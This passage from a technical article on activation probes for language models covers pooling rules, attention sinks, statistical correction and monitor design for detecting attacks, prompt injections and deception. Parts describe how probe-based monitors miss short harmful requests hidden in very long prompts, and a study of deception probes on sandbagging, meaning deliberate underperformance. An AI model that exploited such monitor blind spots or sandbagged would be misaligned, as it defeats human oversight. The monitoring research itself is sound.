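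A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every text. If John comes before Mary in half of the prompts, the analyst needs two schemas and two analyses. Putting both names into one span would avoid this but would mix their signals.

Spans also work for probes, though averaging within a span still dilutes a signal. Under the assumptions of the previous section, if one token in a four-token span has a shift of $5\sigma$, the span's mean gives an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.57 for the mean over a 400-token text.

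### Why the first positions are unusual

In many models, the first token is an *attention sink*, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention from later positions whatever the text is about. It is often also the token with the very large activations mentioned in the previous section. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations to the first token being able to attend only to itself. Its attention step therefore applies the same linear map in every prompt, and this map turns the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced very large activations when they came first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and newlines can behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

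The effect depends on the layer. In Qwen3 8B, the large values appear in layer 7 of 36, and the last two layers cancel them. In between, the affected tokens' vectors point in nearly the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer and has almost the same direction for every input from that layer on.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, examined models that automatically put a fixed beginning-of-text token in front of every prompt. Because the token is fixed and attention is causal, the activation at the first position is the same for every prompt. Its standard deviation across eight prompts was exactly zero at every layer they checked in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In both models, this activation vector was about 14 times as long as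 a typical vector in the middle of the text.

A probe at this position gives every text the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. This result can be used to check the analysis code, since any other value points to an error, such as a difference in padding between the classes.

If all texts have the same length, including such a token in the mean adds the same vector to every text's mean and does not change how a linear probe ranks the texts. If lengths differ, including it causes the length confound described in the previous section.

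Including the first token in the average can distort cosine similarities even between texts of equal length. Suppose the first token's vector has norm 14 and is the same in every text, while an ordinary vector has norm 1. Take two 20-token texts in which the average of the other 19 vectors has norm 0.5, and suppose these two averages are at right angles to each other and to the first token's vector. The cosine similarity between the texts is 0 without the first token and 0.68 with it. For 400-token texts under the same assumptions, including the first token raises the similarity to only 0.005.

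A fixed first token is the same in every text, so excluding it loses no information about the text. In a model without one, the first position may hold a real word or the first half of a prefix trigger, so excluding it can remove part of the signal. Any large values at full stops and newlines remain in the mean after the first position is excluded. An analyst can find them by plotting vector length against position for a few texts.

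Measuring attention to the first token is not a substitute for measuring activations at each position. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding a gate to the attention layers halved the largest activations but left attention to the first token about the same.

The first token can also affect positions far from it. Qwen-2.5-3B adds no fixed token at the start of a text, and Ruscio and colleagues found an attention head in this model where the first token's identity explained 91% of the variation along the main direction of the output at position 64. If the texts in one class more often begin with "The", a probe at position 64 might detect that difference instead of the property under study.

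The next few positions also differ from later ones. The same study measured how much of the variation in attention scores is explained by a token's absolute position, beyond what its distance from the other token explains. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average was 0.30 over the first five positions, 0.08 over the next seven, 0.03 up to position 25 and below 0.02 after that. This is partly because each token divides its attention among all the tokens up to its own position, so one more token makes a much larger difference at position 3 than at position 200. A word at position 3 is therefore a poor match for the same word at position 30.

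### Choosing positions automatically

An analyst may be able to compute a score that predicts which positions are worth reading. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* for natural language autoencoders, which are too slow to run on every token. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in a short paragraph and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Each paragraph takes about 130 tokens to write.

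The researchers compared 13 signals, all available from a single run of the model under study. Some measure the model's uncertainty about the next token, and others measure where its attention goes. A third group measures properties of the activation itself, such as its length or its distance from the activation at the previous position. To test the signals, the researchers generated explanations at every position, 4.7 million in total, for four models and four data sets of prompt injections, lies and hidden words. Another language model judged whether each explanation was about the relevant threat.

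The explanations depended on token position. In user messages that contained an injected instruction, explanations from the instruction's tokens were 13 to 66 times as likely to concern the threat as explanations from the rest of the message.

The signals predicted this only moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.58 and a maximum of 0.80. The strongest signal came from the activation in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and data set. But a ranker that used only the chat structure, such as the speaker and the token's place in the message, beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14. This ranker needs labelled transcripts for training, but it does not require running the model.

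The researchers then limited explanations to 5% of positions and counted how often at least one explanation was about the threat. The table gives this success rate as a share of the rate from explaining every position.

| Data set | Chat structure | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.995 | 0.761 |
| Hidden words | 0.958 | 0.594 |
| Tensor Trust | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Tensor Trust, between 68% and 86% of all explanations were about the threat, so a random choice worked just as well. On Liars' Bench, where the evidence is spread throughout the conversation, the chat-structure ranker reached only 0.813.

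A signal with a high AUROC did not always rank a useful position first. For hidden words in Qwen2.5-7B, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.80, but the explanation at its top-ranked position never concerned the hidden word. This signal measures how much of a vector's length comes from a few dominant coordinates, so it ranks the tokens with very large activations first. Whether high or low values marked useful positions also depended on the threat. Uncertainty about the next token was low at useful positions for injected instructions but high at those for hidden words. An analyst therefore needs labelled examples of the threat to know how to interpret a signal.

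Torrielli and colleagues measured the relevance of explanations, and the best positions for a probe may be different. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) tested probes and ranked positions by a measure called J-Lens loudness. At layer 8 of GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes on the top-ranked positions reached 0.72 accuracy on a four-way classification, compared with 0.59 on random positions.

### Correcting for 1,600 tests

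Suppose an analyst looks for the effect of *zorvex* at 50 positions in each of 32 layers. That makes 1,600 tests. If the trigger has no effect anywhere, about 80 of them will still come out significant at the 5% level.

The best of 1,600 probes will look convincing even if the data contain no signal. If each probe ranks 100 triggered and 100 untriggered test texts, the standard deviation of its AUROC under chance is 0.041. A single probe needs an AUROC of 0.567 to be significant in a one-sided test, but the highest of 1,600 independent probes would typically reach about 0.64 by chance.

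Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to recognise four topics from 64 texts of 256 tokens, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. The highest accuracies they list, from three layers of Mistral-7B, are between 0.395 and 0.415. Accuracies from guessing on 64 texts have a standard deviation of about 0.054, so the best of 256 independent positions would reach about 0.40 by chance. The listed accuracies are so close to this that they are only weak evidence that any position encodes the topic.

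Neighbouring layers and positions have similar activations, so chance results tend to cluster, and a run of significant layers can look like a real effect. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that counts a signal as detected once a probe exceeds its threshold at three consecutive layers. With shuffled labels on a model of protein structure, the rule produced false positives in 12% to 17% of cases, compared with the intended 5%. Requiring five consecutive layers reduced the rate to between 4% and 7%.

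The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,600 tests, a result needs $p < 0.05/1{,}600 \approx 0.00003$, which in the example means an AUROC of about 0.66. Strong signals pass this threshold easily. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) corrected for 49 layers, and its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, had a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$.

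A permutation test takes the similarity between neighbours into account and is usually less strict:

1. Shuffle the labels among the texts. If the texts come in pairs with and without the trigger, swap labels only within pairs.
2. Use the same shuffled labels at all 1,600 combinations, retrain every probe, and record the highest AUROC.
3. Repeat this 999 times.

If $b$ of the 999 shuffled maxima are at least as high as the real one, then $p = (b+1)/1{,}000$. For example, if the real maximum is 0.71 and four shuffles reach it, $p = 0.005$. The 950th shuffled maximum in ascending order can be used as the threshold for every position and layer. If it is 0.65, a position with an AUROC of 0.62 does not pass, although it would have passed if tested alone. Each shuffle must be the same across all positions and layers, because separate shuffles would destroy the correlations that produce runs of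 chance results.

The shuffling should apply to whole texts, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Retraining the probes after each shuffle also matters. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared this permutation test with a bootstrap that resampled the texts but kept the trained probe fixed. The bootstrap's false-positive rate reached 9% where the permutation test's was 2%.

Retraining can take little compute. For probes such as ridge regression, the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each new shuffle takes one matrix-vector product. With 2,000 texts, 999 shuffles of all 1,600 probes would take about $10^{13}$ operations, compared with roughly $10^{16}$ for running an 8-billion-parameter model on the texts once.

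Any other quantity estimated from the data adds uncertainty. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from the probe results and at first obtained $p = 0.0075$. When the test included the variance of that baseline, $p$ rose to 0.0745.

An analyst who wants to identify which positions are affected, rather than show that at least one is, can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/1{,}600$. The results with the $k$ smallest p-values count as discoveries, and on average at most 5% of discoveries should be false.

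Torrielli and colleagues used this procedure, and 162 of their 182 comparisons were significant. A significant difference can still be too small to matter. One of the 162 had an AUROC only 0.004 from 0.5, which was enough for significance because the data set had more than half a million positions.

### Confirming on held-out texts

The analyst can also divide the texts before the search, use one half to find the best position and layer, and test only that combination on the other half. This leaves one test, with a 5% chance of a false positive. In the example without a signal, the best of the 1,600 probes would score about 0.64 on the first half and about 0.50 on the second. All tokens from a text have to stay in the same half, as do all paraphrases of a prompt.

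If there are too few texts to set half aside, nested cross-validation makes the choice repeatedly on different parts of the data and tests each choice on the remainder. The repetition also shows how stable the choice is. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of 50 splits, and layer 29 was chosen in 13.

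The selection inflates results much more in some studies than in others. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best of 12 layers scored only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than a layer chosen on separate data. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer beat the output layer when chosen on the test data but did worse than the output layer when chosen on validation data.

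A probe can pass tests with held-out texts and shuffled labels without finding something the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing can produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. In the EEG study, the largest validated advantage of an intermediate layer was 0.202, but an untrained copy of the model showed the same pattern.

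## Choosing which tokens a probe reads

A search over positions can show where a model encodes a property, but a monitor that accepts or blocks whole prompts needs a single score for each prompt, so it needs a rule for combining positions. Several research groups have compared such rules and ranked them differently. Much of the disagreement arises because they tested different kinds of signals, some of which run through a whole text while others take up a few tokens in nearly a million.

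### Properties of whole passages

In PoolBench, Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The concepts include academic tone, toxicity, hedging and the use of causal connectives. Each concept has about 1,400 passages, usually 300 to 500 tokens long, though those for toxicity and deference can be much shorter. The benchmark evaluates probes on these passages with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the AUROC for eight of the rules, averaged over all 17 concepts.

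| Rule | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Average weighted by the model's own attention | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 |
| Plain mean | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| One random token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
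| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

The winning rule, the hierarchical mean, cuts a passage into four equal chunks, averages the activations in each chunk and then averages the four results. As defined, it is almost the plain mean. In a passage of 301 tokens, the chunks have 76, 76, 76 and 73 tokens, so each token's weight is within about 3% of its weight in the plain mean. The weights can differ more in very short passages, but only two concepts have those. Yet the hierarchical mean scores 0.0099 higher than the plain mean, a larger gap than the 0.0060 between the plain mean and the last token. The definition doesn't explain such a gap, so the benchmark's code may do something different.

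The evidence that plain averaging beats the last token is weaker than the headline result suggests. Agarwal ranked the rules for each concept and model, and treated two rules as different if their average ranks were at least 8.07 places apart. In the published ranks, the hierarchical mean leads the last token by 8.42 places, but the plain mean leads it by only 6.15, which is below that threshold. In Llama, the last token has a higher AUROC than the plain mean. A random token does about as well as the last one, which suggests that most of the concepts a probe can detect appear nearly everywhere in a passage.

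A probe that reads the first token scores at chance, as expected for a fixed beginning-of-text token. Another rule in the benchmark, labelled CLS, is defined the same way but scores 0.663, so it probably reads a different token in practice.

Averaging over the concepts hides large differences between them. On six concepts, including academic tone and code documentation, nearly every rule exceeded 0.90, leaving little to gain. On toxicity, deference, frustration, film-review sentiment, numerical precision and conditionality, the hierarchical mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 in each model. Those six gains contribute at least 0.015 to the hierarchical mean's 0.016 lead in the 17-concept average.

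The remaining five concepts are causation, hedging, contrast, legal formality and negation. Agarwal describes the probes as near chance on them and concludes that the chosen layers do not represent these concepts well enough for any pooling rule to help. But the average AUROC is 0.39 for causation and about 0.41 for hedging, contrast and legal formality. With about 1,400 passages per concept, these values are well below chance, so the probes for these four concepts tend to score passages without the concept higher than passages with it.

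The benchmark's negative examples could explain this. For these five concepts, they are copies of the positive passages with words such as causal connectives removed. If a passage is in the training set and its edited copy is in the test set, the probe is tested on almost the same text with the opposite label. Anything it learned about that particular text then pushes it toward the wrong label.

These are also the concepts whose signal is concentrated in a few words, so they would have been the best test of whether averaging loses such a signal. The benchmark has no backdoor triggers either. Its results are good evidence about properties that extend through a passage, but they can't show which rule to use for a signal on one or two tokens.

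The choice of layer may also have favoured averages, because Agarwal used the layer where mean pooling gave the highest AUROC for each model. Rank correlations between the results at different layers were 0.961 to 0.990, but they were calculated over all combinations of concept and rule. They would be high even if the rules changed order from layer to layer, as long as planning (0.96) stayed much easier to detect than causation (0.39). The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement between layers, averaged 0.86 to 0.92 in the three models but fell to 0.34 for contrast in Llama. Comparing the order of the leading rules within each concept would be a stricter test.

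Changing the method for building a concept direction affected AUROC more than switching from the best pooling rule, the hierarchical mean, to the last token. Averaged over all pooling rules and concepts, AUROC was 0.737 for the difference of means, 0.731 for logistic regression, 0.706 for the main axis along which the differences vary, and 0.591 for RepE. The gap of 0.147 between the best and worst methods is about nine times the gap of 0.016 between the hierarchical mean and the last token. However, this comparison includes the worst construction method but leaves out the worst pooling rule, the first token, which scores 0.278 below the hierarchical mean. A bad choice of token can therefore lower AUROC more than a bad choice of method.

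### Short attacks in very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied a much more concentrated signal. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single-message attacks in their training data have fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long test prompts, they added whole code repositories to a request, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts, made in a similar way, average more than 900,000 tokens.

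Their attention probe uses a small network to turn each token's activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. Each head then averages the values $v \cdot y_j$ across tokens, with weights proportional to $\exp(q \cdot y_j)$, and the probe sums the heads' outputs.

The weights sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so each additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose $q \cdot y$ is 8 at one harmful token and 0 at all the others. Before normalisation, the harmful token has a weight of $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ and every other token has a weight of 1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the harmful token receives 88% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it receives 0.33% and contributes almost nothing to the average. To receive half of the weight, it would need $q \cdot y$ to be about 6 in the short prompt and 13.7 in the long one. Training on short prompts does not require the probe to learn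 the larger value.

The measured errors fit this explanation. On long prompts, the attention probe missed 87.9% of attacks and raised no false alarms. A probe that triggered too often would show the opposite pattern, so these errors don't match Kramár and colleagues' description of the problem as overtriggering.

A probe can avoid this dilution by looking for a short stretch of text with a high score. McKenzie and colleagues had already introduced a probe that does so, called Max of Rolling Means:

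1. Score every token with a linear probe.
2. Average the scores within each run of 40 adjacent tokens.
3. Use the highest of these averages as the score for the text.

More text adds more windows but does not dilute the existing ones. Kramár and colleagues shortened the window to $w = 10$ tokens and replaced the plain average with an attention-weighted one. For one head, the average in the window that ends at position $t$ is

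$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \exp(q \cdot y_j)},$$

and the probe takes the maximum over $t$. The weights now sum to 1 within each window, so text outside the window has no effect on them. A single strong token can also dominate its window, whereas in a plain average it would count for only a tenth.

Their MultiMax probe does not average over tokens at all. Each head computes $v_h \cdot y_j$ at every token and keeps the highest value, and the probe adds up these maxima:

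$$\sum_h \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

Different heads can select different tokens, so the probe can combine evidence from several places in the prompt.

They also tested an older rule based on an exponential moving average. The average starts at zero, and at each token it becomes half its old value plus half the token's score from a linear probe. The text's score is the highest value the average reaches.

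The table compares error rates on attacks and on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
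| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

On short prompts the mean is only slightly worse than the other rules, but on long prompts it misses nearly every attack. The maximum rules catch almost all of these attacks, but some also flag many harmless long prompts. Going from 10 to 20 MultiMax heads raised the false-alarm rate on long prompts from 7.8% to 82.1%. The moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the rolling-window probe and 3% for the attention probe.

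Part of this comes from the thresholds, each of which the researchers set on validation data without long prompts. The highest of 900,000 scores will usually exceed the highest of a few hundred. The small differences in the table are also uncertain. Most of the figures for long attacks match whole numbers out of 231 prompts, so 1.7% and 3.0% would be four and seven misses.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these runs, the rolling-window probe had a lower test error than the attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well as the rolling-window probe, but training it took 22 times as much compute as training on short prompts.

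An automated search led to a similar design. The researchers gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers kept for comparison both take maxima over tokens.

The advantage of these designs seems to depend on how much text length changes between training and use. On short public data sets, where the training and test texts were alike, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for both MultiMax and rolling windows.

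### When averages or the last token do better

McKenzie and colleagues trained six kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the model's actions or answers could lead to serious harm, and tested them on six outside data sets. The attention probe, the mean and a softmax rule that weights each token by its own score performed best, with only small differences between them. The last token was consistently poor. The plain maximum and the rolling maximum came close to the best probes on only one data set, a medical one.

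The researchers suggest that a conversation's stakes often depend on nearly all of its tokens. The sentence "How much should I take?" is harmless in a conversation about sugar for a cake but not in one about heart medicine. The mean also performed best of the rules when training examples were few, perhaps because it has no token weights to learn.

Averaging helps most clearly in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, which does not use a probe. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and had it write 128 tokens imagining each scene. They then compared its activations with those of a vision model given the images. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when captions that are close together in one model belong to images that are close together in the other. It is 1 when the two models arrange the examples in the same way and about 0 when the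 arrangements are unrelated.

| Summary of the generated tokens | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

The mean over the prompt's tokens reached only 0.184, no better than the best single prompt token. Causal attention is a likely reason, since the mean includes vectors that the model computed from only part of the caption. The generated tokens avoid this problem because they all come after the caption. Different parts of the generated text also seem to hold different information about the scene, since combining the averages from its first, middle and last thirds worked better than using any third alone.

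Averaging more generated tokens did not always help. When Qwen3-14B processed text written by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, alignment rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. The researchers suspect that the text conflicted with what Qwen had learned. In one example, OLMo's text placed a Dublin power station in Canada. Alignment describes how a large set of texts is arranged as a whole, so a probe for a single labelled property would not necessarily gain as much from averaging.

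The best rule can also depend on whether the task is to detect a concept or to measure how much of a text concerns it. Hazenoot and colleagues tested both tasks on environmental, social and governance content in financial texts, using four models and 2,000 labelled sentences per topic. For detection, the most accurate probes used the last token for environmental sentences (95.1%) and max pooling for social (92.2%) and governance sentences (86.4%). The 95% confidence intervals for such accuracies are ±1 to 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better.

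To test how well scores measure the amount of text about a topic, ten-sentence paragraphs were built with varying numbers of sentences about it. The mean-pooled score tracked this number best, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 across models and topics. The rules that had been most accurate at detection gave correlations of 0.61 to 0.89. A maximum can be high with one strong sentence and then change little when four more are added.

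The last token may work well on environmental sentences because of the prompt. The researchers put each sentence inside a prompt that asks about the topic, so the last token is where the model is about to answer. Changing this prompt shifted the last-token probe's accuracy on governance by 3 to 5 points. The last token of an ordinary passage doesn't come just before an answer, which may be why it does less well in PoolBench.

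Ennadir and colleagues trained output layers on the pooled activations of several language models and found an even stronger dependence on the task. The table shows their results for Llama3-8B, including those for a weighted average with one learned weight for each position.

| Task | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Learned position weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bank customers' questions | 45.1% | 87.6% | 75.3% | 88.9% |
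| Classifying tweets | 60.4% | 67.3% | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Predicting the next token (top ten) | 90.6% | 56.0% | 32.2% | 87.4% |

The last token's lead in next-token prediction is expected, because the model uses that position to make its prediction. In Mistral-7B, training produced suitable weights for each task, nearly equal for text classification and concentrated on the final token for next-token prediction. It failed to do so in GPT-2, where the learned weights reached 54.0% on next-token prediction, compared with 84.6% for the last token.

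Learned attention was less reliable in the larger models. In Llama3-8B, its accuracy on the bank questions averaged 51.1%, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

### False alarms and the choice of rule

These studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't directly show what each rule gains and loses, but the noise model from the dilution calculation allows a direct comparison. The table below gives the share of texts with a signal that each rule would detect, assuming texts of 400 tokens, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and thresholds that flag 1% of texts without a signal. The figures for the window are approximate because neighbouring windows overlap.

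| Signal | Mean | Highest 10-token average | Highest single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token raised by $5\sigma$ | 2% | 5% | 83% |
| Ten adjacent tokens raised by $2\sigma$ | 9% | 99% | 19% |
| All 400 tokens raised by $0.25\sigma$ | more than 99% | 14% | 3% |

Each rule works well for one shape of signal and poorly for the other two, and the window length has to suit the signal too. A plain average over ten tokens reduces the single $5\sigma$ token to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise in that average, and McKenzie and colleagues' window of 40 tokens would reduce it to 0.8.

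The maximum has an additional cost in longer texts. If a fixed threshold produces false alarms on 1% of harmless texts with 400 tokens, the false-alarm rate for texts of $T$ tokens is

$$1 - 0.99^{T/400}.$$

This gives 2% for 800 tokens, about 10% for 4,000 and nearly 100% for 900,000. In the Gemini study, the rate also rose with prompt length, but the rates on long prompts were lower than these, partly because real scores are correlated and the code in a long prompt may rarely resemble an attack.

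Raising the threshold brings the false alarms back down but makes the probe less sensitive. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% means raising the threshold from $4.1\sigma$ at 400 tokens to $5.6\sigma$ at 900,000. The share of $5\sigma$ signals that the maximum detects then falls from 83% to 28%. An analyst can set the threshold on harmless texts as long as those the monitor will receive, or use separate thresholds for different lengths.

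When the shape of the signal is unknown, an analyst can use all three rules and flag a text if any of them exceeds its threshold. Setting each threshold to allow a third of the permitted false alarms keeps the total rate at or below 1%. In the example, this combination would detect about 76% of the single strong tokens, compared with 83% for the maximum alone, and about 99% of the other two signals. If the score of every token is kept, combining the rules takes little extra computation because all three can use the same scores.

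| Expected signal | Rule | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a known position | The score at that position | No increase with text length, because there is no search |
| One token at an unknown position | The maximum over token scores | From 1% at 400 tokens to about 10% at 4,000 if the threshold stays fixed and noise is independent |
| A short span at an unknown position | The highest window average, with a window about as long as the span | Also increase with length, since longer texts have more windows |
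| The whole text, or the amount of a concept in it | The mean over tokens | No increase with length if harmless texts of all lengths have the same average score |
| Unknown | Mean, window and maximum together | At most 1% if each rule has a third of that allowance, with thresholds set for the length of the texts |

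## Checking whether a probe's conclusion depends on the tokens averaged

A poorly chosen pooling rule makes a monitor somewhat less accurate. It can do more harm in a study of how a model works, where researchers draw conclusions from whether a score rises or falls, or from the layer at which a signal disappears. They can reach opposite conclusions from the same model and texts, depending on which tokens' activations they use.

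### A deception probe with two opposite results

An experiment from September 2026 provides an example. Its author had earlier trained linear probes to tell deceptive replies from honest ones in role-play dialogues, and had tested them on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In five models the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes mostly scored deceptive replies below honest ones. The difference in reply format was a possible cause. The role-play replies are free dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers with reasoning and markup tags, all of which are included in a mean over the whole reply.

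To test this, the author replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed template, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option chosen in the original reply. After exploratory runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the author chose to compare two pooling rules, the mean over the whole reply and the mean over its last four tokens. The author then froze the protocol, including the two rules and the main measure, before analysing a third model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This prevents an analyst from trying many windows and reporting the one with the largest effect.

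For each rule, the author trained a logistic-regression probe on 287 role-play replies, at a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. Each probe then scored both versions of 912 sandbagging replies.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The main measure was the difference between the two changes. It came to 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448.

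The first row alone would suggest that format explains most of the reversal, since the template brings the AUROC much closer to 0.5. But in the second row, the original replies show no reversal, and the template creates one. If the two classes are of similar size, the standard deviation of a chance-level AUROC on 912 replies is about 0.02, so 0.577 and 0.385 are both clearly different from 0.5.

The experiment does not show why the two rules give different results. Because each rule had its own probe, the cause could be the tokens the probes scored or the weights they had learned. Scoring both kinds of average with both probes would separate these possible causes. The windows also contain different text in the two versions. In the template, the last four tokens always include the end of the chosen option, while in an original reply they may be closing markup.

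It is also unclear what the labels mean once the template is in place. The template deletes the reasoning for which a reply was labeled "deceptive", but the label stays. The 3B model also processed existing replies rather than writing its own. Most deceptive replies answer questions from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, and most honest ones answer questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a score based only on the source of the question predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, but this check relied on only 21 deceptive MMLU replies and 29 honest WMDP replies.

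The result comes from one template and one held-out model. That model belongs to the same family as one of the exploratory models and was among the five in the earlier study. On Gemma, the template hardly changed the AUROC under whole-reply averaging. The interval leaves out variation from retraining the probes, because the bootstrap resampled only the test replies. When the author later corrected an error in how some training replies began, the difference was still 0.395.

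### A forbidden concept that fades or persists

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B still represents a concept internally when a user tells it not to mention that concept. They wrote prompts about 17 concepts. One version of a prompt only sets a scene ("Describe an arctic environment."), another adds "Include white bear in the description." and a third adds "Do not mention white bear." For each concept, they trained linear probes whose output runs from 0 to 1.

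With last-token pooling, the forbidden concept was easiest to detect in layers 1 to 4 and then faded, whereas with mean pooling it stayed detectable through nearly all the layers. The table shows the average probe output for three choices of tokens, each at the layer where the output differed most between forbidding the concept and leaving it out.

| Tokens read | Layer | Concept absent | Concept requested | Concept forbidden |
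|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 |
| Mean over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 |
| Tokens that name the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that processing the instruction briefly makes the concept more accessible, and that later layers weaken the concept. But the first row shows an odd result at layer 3, where a prompt that asks for a white bear scores no higher than a prompt that never mentions one.

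The wording of the prompts may explain this. "Do not mention white bear." has the concept directly before the final full stop, while "Include white bear in the description." has three words in between. If early layers mostly copy information between nearby tokens, the full stop would receive information from "bear" in the first prompt and from "description" in the second. The peak at layer 3 would then reflect the distance to the concept rather than the prohibition. A prompt such as "Do not mention white bear in the description." would test this, because it ends the same way as the request.

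The prompt's wording can explain the persistence under mean pooling. A prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", and the mean includes the activations at those words. Ramnauth and Scassellati's scores for the concept's own tokens support this. At layer 0, before any layer has processed the text, the average output is 0.802 whether the prompt requests or forbids the concept. The two averages must be equal because an activation at that stage depends only on its own token. So most of the score is available from the words alone.

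Comparing requested and forbidden concepts at these tokens is more informative, because only the instruction before them differs. In the nine layers with published values, forbidding the concept lowers the score by at most 0.074, at layer 12, where it is 0.830 instead of 0.903. The prohibition therefore has little effect on the representation of the concept where the prompt names it.

The two pooling rules measure different things, so their results here are compatible. Mean pooling shows that some tokens of the prompt still carry the concept. In the later layers, the last token, where the model starts to write its reply, carries less of a forbidden concept than of a requested one. A plot of the probe's output for every token and layer would show both results together. However, the evidence for fading comes from a single model, because the replications in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT used only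 mean pooling.

Neither measurement shows whether the remaining representation affects the reply. Replies written under a prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to the plain scene, by 0.012 on a similarity scale, but less close by about the same amount than replies to prompts that forbade something unrelated, such as flowers. These comparisons are inconclusive because some replies in both comparison groups named the concept outright, which raises their similarity. Activation patching at the concept's tokens would be a more direct test.

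### Harmfulness and refusal at separate positions

Earlier work found a "refusal direction" in chat models. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse, and researchers often took it to represent harmfulness as well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) showed that this conclusion depended on which token's activations researchers read. They usually read the last token of the whole prompt, which in a chat model is a formatting token after the user's message. Zhao and colleagues also read the last token of the message itself. They had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the formatting tokens after the message are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

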